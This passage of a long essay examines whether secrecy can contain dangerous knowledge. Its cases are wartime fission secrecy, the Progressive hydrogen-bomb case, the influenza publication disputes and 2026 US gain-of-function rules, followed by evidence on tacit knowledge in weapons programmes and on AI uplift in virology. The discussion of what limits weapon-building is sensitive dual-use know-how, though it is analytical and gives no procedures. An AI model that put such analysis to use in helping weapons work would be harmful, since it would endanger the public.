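In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. Turner thought the paper was probably too speculative to do harm, but he asked Szilard's opinion and then delayed publication. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Any voluntary system has this weakness, since authors can't hold back a dangerous result if they don't recognise the danger.

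Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley paper. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send papers on fission to his committee, which would clear the harmless ones for publication and circulate the others privately. Within a few weeks the committee controlled nearly all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

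Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier. He too promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. But Breit was a member of the National Academy of Sciences and could act through one of its committees, whereas Szilard had no permanent job. Breit also needed only the editors of a few American journals to agree, while Szilard had needed scientists in four countries. And by June 1940 France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

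### What the silence cost Germany

Fermi's unpublished measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons is the best candidate for a secret that changed the war. German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that came mostly from one plant in Norway, and never had enough of it. Weart writes that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

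Other historians give the secret less weight. Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, argues that another physicist had told German Army Ordnance that impurities had probably spoiled the measurement. On his account, the army chose heavy water because purifying enough carbon looked too expensive. By early 1942 the army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed the research to a civilian council.

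Historians also disagree about how well the Germans understood the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Weart says they never worked out that it needed pounds of material rather than tons. But a German army report from February 1942 contained an estimate of the amount needed that was roughly in the right range.

Walker's account seems safer. A reactor would have been only a start, and the American project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Germany was unlikely to find such resources while fighting the Soviet Union. Still, secrecy took little effort, and it would have been reckless in 1940 to assume that the German army would lose interest.

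The carbon secret also depended on luck, because Fermi's silence would have achieved nothing if the Germans had measured carbon correctly. The secrecy kept the result from allies too. French physicists who escaped to Britain with their heavy water kept working with it, and the British adopted their view that carbon was a poor choice.

### The missing papers

Soviet physicists learned a great deal from the open literature before papers stopped appearing. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) urged military work on atomic energy and cited recent research, most of it published abroad.

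A year later another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, according to a profile by Scientific Russia. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

Flerov's letter, which people sometimes credit with starting the Soviet project, probably helped, but Stalin would have heard about the bomb without it. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* explains that Soviet spies had already reported the British and American work soon after the German invasion of June 1941. The Wilson Center credits both the scientists and the intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

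Flerov's reasoning matters more for countries without spies. If a busy field suddenly stops publishing, outsiders can guess that somebody has found something important. Breit's committee reduced this problem slightly by allowing harmless papers, but Flerov still noticed. A gradual slowdown might have been harder to notice, but it would have let more information out.

### Secret from birth

Once the US Army took over the bomb project, it enforced secrecy with guards, censorship and compartmentalization. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Weart says in his 2018 interview that the scientists soon realized they would get nothing done that way and shared information anyway.

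Secrecy kept Germany from learning much about the Manhattan Project, but it failed against the Soviet Union. One likely reason is that almost everyone on the project wanted to defeat Hitler, while a few people wanted to help Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with authorized access to the project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test.

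On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released Henry Smyth's official history of the project. It explained the physics and the organisation but not how to design or build a bomb. Groves approved it partly to set a clear limit on what scientists could discuss. A Soviet translation appeared within months and included a remark about a reactor problem that a later American edition had dropped. The omission drew attention to the remark, much as gaps in the journals had alerted Flerov.

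Some American scientists thought the remaining secrets would not last. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar during the war and had sworn no oath about the bomb, tried that autumn to work out the details for themselves. They sympathised with the argument, described in Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, that secrecy might gain some time but would badly damage American science, because research depends on open communication.

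Congress took the opposite view in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. The category covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret automatically, whoever thought of it, and stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers later called this "born secret". The law might have covered the Pennsylvania physicists' seminar notes if they had begun a year later.

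The law also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain started its own programme and tested a weapon in 1952, so the law harmed an ally without stopping it from getting the bomb. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules so that companies could build power stations.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Flerov was there, according to the Nuclear Museum. The bomb closely followed the American design that Fuchs had described. Bostrom estimates that spying saved only a year or two, which suggests that Soviet physicists would soon have built a bomb without Fuchs. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* credits Bohr with supplying missing information in an interview in November 1945, but this is hard to believe, since Fuchs had given a fuller account five months earlier.

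American officials had misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb because they believed the secret would hold. Groves had expected it to take as long as twenty years, and in July 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date. The Chicago scientists had made a much closer estimate in 1945. They had asked what a capable physicist in another country could work out, while Groves put more trust in secrecy and in a supposed Soviet shortage of uranium.

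### The *Progressive* case

The courts came close to testing the doctrine in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, wrote an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He used published sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government said the article contained restricted data and sued to block its publication.

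In March, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He reasoned that wrongly silencing it would damage free speech, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear annihilation. His reasoning resembles Joy's wager, which More criticised, and it too depends on whether a ban would reduce the risk. If one journalist could assemble the information from open sources, others could too.

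Within months, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, put similar information in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government may treat a private citizen's ideas as secret from the moment they are formed.

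The court order delayed Morland's article by about six months and probably made it more useful to anyone who wanted a hydrogen bomb. Without the lawsuit, a reader could not have known whether Morland was right, but the government confirmed that he was close by going to court. Officials couldn't object to an accurate article without vouching for it. Whether a reader could have used the article to build a bomb is a separate question.

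### Two arguments about influenza

In biology, scientists and editors have mostly decided whether to publish dangerous research. In October 2005 American researchers published in *Nature* the completed genome of the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and a related team reported in *Science* that it had recreated the virus. At the government's request, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel of outside experts, looked at the papers shortly before publication and unanimously supported publishing them.

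Kurzweil and Joy objected in the *New York Times* a few days later. They called publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought recreating the virus would be easier than building an atomic bomb. They asked for international agreements to limit such publications and for a large programme to develop defences against viruses.

Scientists who favoured publication said it would help others recognise dangerous strains and test vaccines and drugs. It has helped to some extent. Researchers later found that vaccines for the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice against the 1918 virus, which suggests that many people now have some immunity to it. Nobody is known to have misused the genome in the two decades since publication, but this is only mildly reassuring, for the reason Rees gave Pinker.

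Kurzweil and Joy also objected late. Researchers had been publishing the genome in pieces since the 1990s, and five of its eight segments were already public. Withholding it would have been much more effective before the first piece appeared, but the danger was harder to see then. Editors who judge one paper at a time may never see an obvious point at which to stop publishing.

A second dispute lasted longer. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. In December the advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The request was unprecedented, and the editors agreed to delay publication.

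In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which they later extended to about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly influenza experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

At the end of March the board reversed its advice after its members read revised papers and heard new evidence, including a clearer account of how little harm Fouchier's airborne virus had done to the ferrets. They supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

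The board also had a practical reason to change its mind. It had wanted officials to send the missing details to researchers and health authorities with a good reason to see them, but nobody could set up such a system quickly. American law made it hard for the government to withhold unclassified research from the public, export rules complicated sharing with other countries, and it was unclear who would decide which scientists to trust. Szilard's plan in 1939 had relied on a few laboratories whose leaders mostly knew each other. By 2012, health workers in many countries had a claim to see the information, so a restricted list would have been either unfair or very long.

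### American policy since May 2025

The H5N1 dispute began only after the experiments were finished, when reviewers, editors and a conference audience already knew about them. American officials have since tried to intervene earlier by controlling funding. The government paused it for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, then reviewed such experiments case by case. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

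The day before, President Trump signed an order that stopped federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote new rules. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order covered changes that could make a disease more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told grant holders that month and the next how it would carry out the order, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

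The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and NIH released it eight days later. It forbids federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain dangerous results, if these could seriously harm society. It can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of named pathogens.

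Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that, despite the ban, agencies may still fund research with only the potential to become dangerous, after a review by the institution and an independent government-wide board. Institutions must check all their biological research, and those that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. How much the ban covers therefore depends a good deal on how the board separates a substantial risk from a mere potential.

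Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and thinks it would prohibit both the H5N1 experiments and the recreation of the 1918 virus. The American Society for Microbiology fears that broad categories will hinder research on real outbreaks, as CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some supporters of tighter rules worry about vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

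The critics have a point about vagueness, but a precise list would show readers which experiments officials fear most. It would also miss anything nobody had thought of, much as the Berkeley physicists missed the importance of their paper in 1940.

A larger gap is that the policy covers only research connected to federal money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November that officials still needed new legislation before they could stop dangerous research at every American organisation. Federal money does reach some foreign laboratories, and NIH had supported Fouchier's work in Rotterdam as well as Kawaoka's. But privately funded companies and governments that pay for their own research can carry on. Wain-Hobson adds that purely computational work is generally still allowed, although officials plan to monitor how AI is changing biology.

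Agencies had until mid-November to explain how they would apply the policy. Separately, NIH (2026) proposed in August to replace its laboratory safety rules with rules covering all biological hazards. The existing rules date from the 1970s and deal mainly with altered DNA. Better laboratory safety helps prevent accidents, but it does not limit what researchers publish.

### When secrecy is worth trying

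| What people tried to hide | How long it held | What it bought | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | About a month at Columbia | Nothing | Very little |
| The carbon result, 1940 | Against Germany, for the whole war | Perhaps a slower German project | The British also neglected carbon |
| The design of the atomic bomb | Against Germany, for the whole war, but the Soviet Union had it by June 1945 | Surprise in 1945, and probably little delay afterwards | Slower research, a break with Britain and false confidence |
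| Morland's article, 1979 | About six months | Nothing obvious | An order against a magazine, and confirmation that he was close |
| Details of the H5N1 experiments | About nine months after the Malta conference | Time for a public debate and a pause | Delay for people who monitor bird flu |

The number of laboratories matters because each has to trust all the others. Suppose a laboratory gains 1 unit of benefit from publishing now, *V* units if everyone keeps the secret, and nothing if it stays silent while someone else publishes. If *p* is the chance that all the others stay silent, it should join them only when

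*pV* > 1

Suppose also that each of the others is 95 per cent likely to stay silent, independently of the rest. With two others, *p* is about 90 per cent, so *V* needs to be only slightly more than 1. With thirty others, *p* falls to 21 per cent, and *V* has to be nearly 5. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

This is roughly how Joliot reasoned. Doubting that everyone else would wait was enough reason for him to publish, even without wanting a German bomb or caring much about fame. The war made shared secrecy much more valuable, and Breit's committee made it easier to trust other American laboratories, because the journals would hold their papers too.

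Scientists are less likely to share a motive for secrecy when the danger is uncertain. In 1940 nearly every physicist in America could see why Hitler should not have a bomb. In 2012 influenza researchers disagreed about whether publishing would help terrorists more than health authorities, though both sides wanted to save lives.

Keeping a discovery secret cannot delay a rival who is about to make it too, even if everyone in the group stays silent. The French and Columbia groups found the fission neutrons within weeks of each other, so neither could have kept the discovery secret for long. Secrecy about carbon lasted because the Germans had made a mistake, and other countries took years to build the bomb because they needed factories as well as knowledge.

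The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. During the Second World War, the Allies used the time to build the atomic bomb first. The United States then had the only atomic bombs for about four years, but governments failed to agree on international control in that time. Delaying the publication of research on a dangerous virus by a year could save many lives if scientists used the year to develop and stockpile a vaccine, but would achieve much less if they spent it debating who could read the paper.

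## Is written knowledge enough to build a weapon?

Leaked knowledge does harm only if someone can use it. Joy assumed that people soon could, because his three technologies would require knowledge but no rare materials. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues nearly the opposite about the atomic bomb, claiming that designing one depends on tacit knowledge, which designers have but can't get from documents. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, it argues, be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, and a country that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

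The idea of tacit knowledge came from the chemist Michael Polanyi. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi's motive was to protect science from state planning. If only working scientists have the skill that research depends on, officials can't manage research for them. The idea has often served people who wanted to be left alone, though that doesn't make it wrong.

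### From 43 people to 3,000

The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a later version of the 1995 argument, describes how Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because putting a bomb together would be obvious once the plutonium existed. In May 1942, Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

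In April 1943, a physicist explained the basic idea of the bomb to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. The practical problems were what kept the staff busy. The armed forces had no suitable hardware to offer, and the staff had to learn to purify and shape metals that hardly anyone had handled. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, so the plutonium weapon they had planned would fail. Oppenheimer had to be talked out of resigning. The replacement design required the physicists to understand how explosives and fluids behave, and their work was too mathematical until a British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor, supplied much of the physical intuition. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, who was used to handling very small specimens.

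The growth of Los Alamos is good evidence that building the bomb took more than physics, but weaker evidence that it took more than written knowledge. Some of the new staff were there because the laboratory took on plutonium purification, which the first plan had left out. The discovery about reactor plutonium supplied a missing fact that could be written down. Many of the other gaps may have been in metallurgy or engineering, which also have textbooks. MacKenzie accepts that this is possible, and says that historians had not studied the project with his question in mind.

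### Copying a bomb from a description

A better test is what happened when a country had the description and not the people. The table uses MacKenzie's approximate dates.

| Country | From start to first test | Help with design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–45 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–49 | A detailed description from Fuchs, but no designers |
| Britain | 1947–52 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
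| France | 1955–60 | None known |
| China | About 1955–64 | Some papers that Soviet advisers had shredded badly |
| India | About 1964–74 | Unclear |

The Soviet physicists had their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and was questioned about why he needed so many, but he ended up needing several times that number. He said later that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. He had some reason to play down the help of spies, but the engineering problems were serious enough that the government made a general with factory experience his deputy.

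Britain had the knowledge and some of the people who had worked at Los Alamos. These veterans, including Fuchs, wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. In 1944 officials had pictured an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. The designers changed the bomb's core twice, partly so they could finish assembling the bomb in flight, and they filled gaps between badly fitting parts with adhesive tape.

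American officials say that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan still took several years to master it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq searched the published literature thoroughly and bought a lot of advanced equipment, but was short of skilled staff and had no finished design by 1991. Libya bought parts of a weapons programme from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used them.

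Written instructions can leave out practical details that a builder needs. Iranian engineers had the materials and instructions for building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but their centrifuges kept destroying themselves. Carrigan reports that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the machines. The engineers worked this out themselves, after losing a number of machines and probably some weeks.

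The dates in the table are weak evidence because every country in it also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, usually the larger job, and the countries gave the work different priorities. MacKenzie says nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. He also points out that the first test in every other country seems to have succeeded, which counts against his own argument. If bomb-making skill passed only from person to person, some of these isolated teams should have failed.

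The best-known failures were those of the Livermore laboratory in California, which opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two tests, in 1953, were fizzles. The first left the tower that held the bomb standing. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, though, so its failures are better evidence of the risks of an original design than of the difficulty of copying a proven one.

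### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed dozens of people from the American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s these people had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but the designers didn't trust even this seemingly complete written knowledge on its own. They counted a prediction as pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it. One said the programs explained at best 95 per cent of what happened, and sometimes only half.

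The rest of a weapon designer's skill was judgement, learned by working beside older colleagues who criticised every proposal. A new designer with a strong background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had between 50 and 70 good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write a secret textbook on weapon design but gave up. Factory workers also filled gaps in the specifications, and for one delicate cleaning step a trained eye was more reliable than any instrument.

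These witnesses had a reason to stress the role of judgement. The laboratories were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, and they could argue that designers needed tests to maintain their skills. But the minority of staff who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the programmers, who might have wanted to say that their software was sufficient. A more serious problem with the testimony is that most of the designers had worked on small, highly refined weapons, where slight errors matter more than they do in large, crude ones.

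Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, later revised this account in "Repairing Credibility", a 2012 paper with Christopher Henke. The paper examines how the weapons laboratories restored confidence in their knowledge after American nuclear testing ended in 1992. They relied more on simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. If Sims is right, tacit knowledge isn't simply lost as people retire, because an institution can rebuild its expertise on a different basis. But Los Alamos had a large budget and a working arsenal to study, and a country that had disarmed decades earlier would have neither.

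Designers can also become more confident without becoming more skilled. During an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, they increasingly trusted their programs, but a test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how much some weapons deteriorated with age.

### How far the bomb could be uninvented

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi called the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". Their academic version is more careful, and gives several reasons why the bomb would be easier to invent a second time.

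Even if weapons designers forgot how to build a bomb, everybody would still know that it could be done. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was worth an enormous effort, and Hiroshima removed the doubt. Scientists in later programmes also knew which approaches had worked, so they could concentrate on one and save the expense of trying several.

People can also learn relevant skills in related industries. Nuclear power station workers learn to handle the same metals, and miners and makers of conventional weapons know about shaped explosions. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never hired foreign weapons designers. They sent their own graduates abroad, often to train in peaceful nuclear work, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. In the 1990s, Western governments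 worried that unemployed Soviet designers would go to work for rogue states, and paid less attention to foreign students training in the West.

Some tacit knowledge becomes explicit over time, or is built into a machine that anyone can buy. And a group that wanted only a crude device might skip much of what national programmes did. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could succeed with ordinary tools once it had the nuclear material. He later signed a more cautious analysis that put more emphasis on skill. MacKenzie leaves the question open because no one is known to have tried.

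The remaining claim of the uninvention argument is that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction. Dennis similarly thinks that a programme without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) broadens the argument from designers to the whole system that supports them, including factories, budgets, training and the belief that the weapons are worth having. He calls taking this system apart "unmaking", and accepts that a disarmed state with enough determination could probably rebuild it. A delay of some years could still be valuable if inspectors were watching.

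### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, which tested bomb design separately from the other steps in making a weapon. The name referred to the unknown number of countries that might follow the first four nuclear powers. The laboratory asked recent physics graduates, without access to secret information, to design a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government will release about the experiment.

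The experiment worked like this:

1. Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966.
2. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid secret material.
3. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer with a raised eyebrow.
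4. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to test something they described the test in detail, and experienced designers whose names they didn't know calculated the result and sent it back.

They chose plutonium and the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers said this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that a government in a hurry might have preferred the quicker design. They finished their design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. They then toured government offices to present it in the style of a television news programme, still without knowing whether it would work. After the last briefing, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as large as the one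 at Hiroshima.

Three people with no apprenticeship produced a workable design from the library, when Los Alamos had needed many specialists. This is the best evidence against a strong version of MacKenzie's thesis. Dobson thought their big advantage over the wartime physicists was knowing that a bomb could work. The three also had twenty years of new publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics.

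But nobody built the weapon. The report assumed that the imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a test bunker. It put the cost of the plutonium facilities at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The designers also never had to get a real experiment to work, or deal with the failed castings and puzzling measurements on which Britain and the Soviet Union spent so much effort. If Nautilus is right, they asked questions in writing and got reliable answers from people with years of experience, which is much more help than a library gives.

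The physicists weren't typical either. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. That is fair for a design on paper, but the experiment did not test whether a few clever people could build a working bomb, only whether they could design one. The result also narrows the uninvention argument, since someone could probably design a crude weapon again even if every living designer were gone. The hardest skills to recover would be those of the people who make the parts.

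### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

For biological weapons, the closest thing to a real test of Joy's premise is the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. The sect had plenty of money, some members with scientific training, and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, against people in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from either.

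The sect had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing at least thirteen. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that the chemical programme got further partly because the people working on it had more suitable skills.

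Aum's failure doesn't clearly show that the need for tacit knowledge protects everyone, although people often cite it as proof. Genetic tests later showed that the sect's anthrax came from a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people. Better technique wouldn't have made it deadly, so the sect failed at least partly because it didn't get the right material. Its leader also chose projects on religious grounds and promoted people for their loyalty. A more sensible group with the same skills might have done better, although it would also be less likely to want to try.

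### What Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), studied government programmes, where money and loyalty were less of a problem. Both interviewed people who had worked on biological weapons and found much the same pattern as MacKenzie. When the Soviet Union built a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff had written instructions from an existing military site, but they still needed years of work and the transfer of experienced specialists before the plant could produce what the instructions described.

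Vogel also looked at the case that alarmed people most in 2002, when a laboratory in New York State made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA bought by post. She found that the work also depended on techniques the laboratory had refined over many years, which other scientists had trouble reproducing from the papers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasised organisation more. Skill builds up in groups whose members stay together, talk freely and learn from each other's mistakes. Secrecy interferes with this because people in a covert programme can't discuss their failures with outsiders, and often can't discuss them with colleagues in the next building. By her account, a small group in hiding has a harder task than a government, even if both have the same documents.

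These findings are good evidence that a genome alone is not a weapon, but they cover a limited set of cases. The Soviet plant was meant to produce anthrax by the tonne, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. Much of the skill went into quantity and consistency, which matter less for a contagious disease because it multiplies as it spreads. Most of the programmes also predate modern biotechnology.

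### When a skill becomes a product

The main objection to Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is that biologists keep turning skills into things that people can buy. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which copies small pieces of DNA. In its early days, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, companies sold machines that did the job, and users only had to learn to operate them. Similarly, he says, other laboratories could hardly build early particle accelerators without hiring someone from the Berkeley group that invented them.

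Making viruses from their sequences has also become easier. The poliovirus project took about three years. In 2003 another American team assembled a somewhat smaller virus that infects only bacteria in two weeks. In 2016 Canadian researchers used DNA from a commercial supplier to re-create horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, for roughly $100,000. A committee that advises the World Health Organization on smallpox reported that the work had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time.

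That last judgement needs some care because the Canadian team specialized in this family of viruses. Skills that seem ordinary to them might take a beginner years to learn. A machine that automates one step doesn't make the others easier, and someone still has to notice when its output is wrong. Iraq had these problems with purchased equipment in the 1980s.

Still, the trend is mostly toward needing less tacit knowledge. Few biologists today could do by hand what their machines do, and they don't need to. The tacit barrier is therefore real but may be shrinking, and nobody has measured well how fast. Joy's premise was premature in 2000, but Vogel's evidence can't rule out that it will become true.

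### Can a language model teach a knack?

AI models might lower the barrier in a different way. Much of what is called tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been written down. The Iranian engineers' problem with sweat, for example, can be explained in one sentence once someone has found the cause. A model trained on thousands of accounts of failed experiments might suggest the likely cause of a new failure. It can't pass on a skill that nobody can put into words. It also can't feel whether someone is holding a pipette properly, although it can analyze a photograph of the result.

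Models do this very well in written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, covers practical laboratory problems that are hard to look up. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 the following month, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone.

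Those are written tests, which can't show whether someone can carry out the plan in practice. In a trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet only. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a set of tasks modelled on part of a virologist's work. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

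Taken alone, that result shows no benefit from the models, but those nine successes are too few to show much else. A rough calculation puts the true effect anywhere from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and a six-point gain would nearly double the success rate.

On the individual tasks, though, the AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Because the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the results, it also deserves less trust than the one they planned in advance.

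The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It also shows that written tests can be misleading, since models that outscored experts on them made little visible difference to beginners' work in the lab.

### Stronger models, different users

The models in that trial are more than a year old, and developers describe newer models in stronger terms. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

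This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because they studied novices, who lacked tacit skill. A well-resourced group presumably has a laboratory and someone who knows how to work in it, so it already has that skill. It may lack only explicit knowledge from a neighbouring field, which is what a language model is best at supplying. AI may therefore do more for people who are already partly competent. There are far fewer of them than Joy had in mind, but they are more dangerous.

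Developers' assessments also have weaknesses as evidence. A company tests its own product under a deadline, mostly with written tasks and expert opinion. It has commercial reasons to play down the danger, but also reasons to be cautious, since applying safeguards too early is less harmful than applying them after a disaster. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the strongest claims rest on the kind of evidence that overstated how much models helped novices in 2025.

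### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would need to be larger. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent. Even detecting a tripling would take about 100 in each. They could use fewer if they gave people more time, because it is hard to compare two groups when very few people in either succeed.

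They would also need groups that the 2025 trial didn't have. One should work with an experienced teacher beside them at the bench. If tacit skill is what novices lack, the group with a teacher should do far better than the group with the internet, and the gap between them would show how much there is for AI to convey. If a model closed most of that gap, it would be strong evidence for Joy's view. If it closed almost none, while scoring higher than the teacher on a written test, Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would look right. Two more groups should have some laboratory training, one with AI and one without, since the developers' warnings are mostly about such people.

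At the end of the study, the researchers should ask people to repeat a task without the AI, to see whether they have learned the skill or only relied on it. Reliance may be just as worrying for as long as people have access to the AI.

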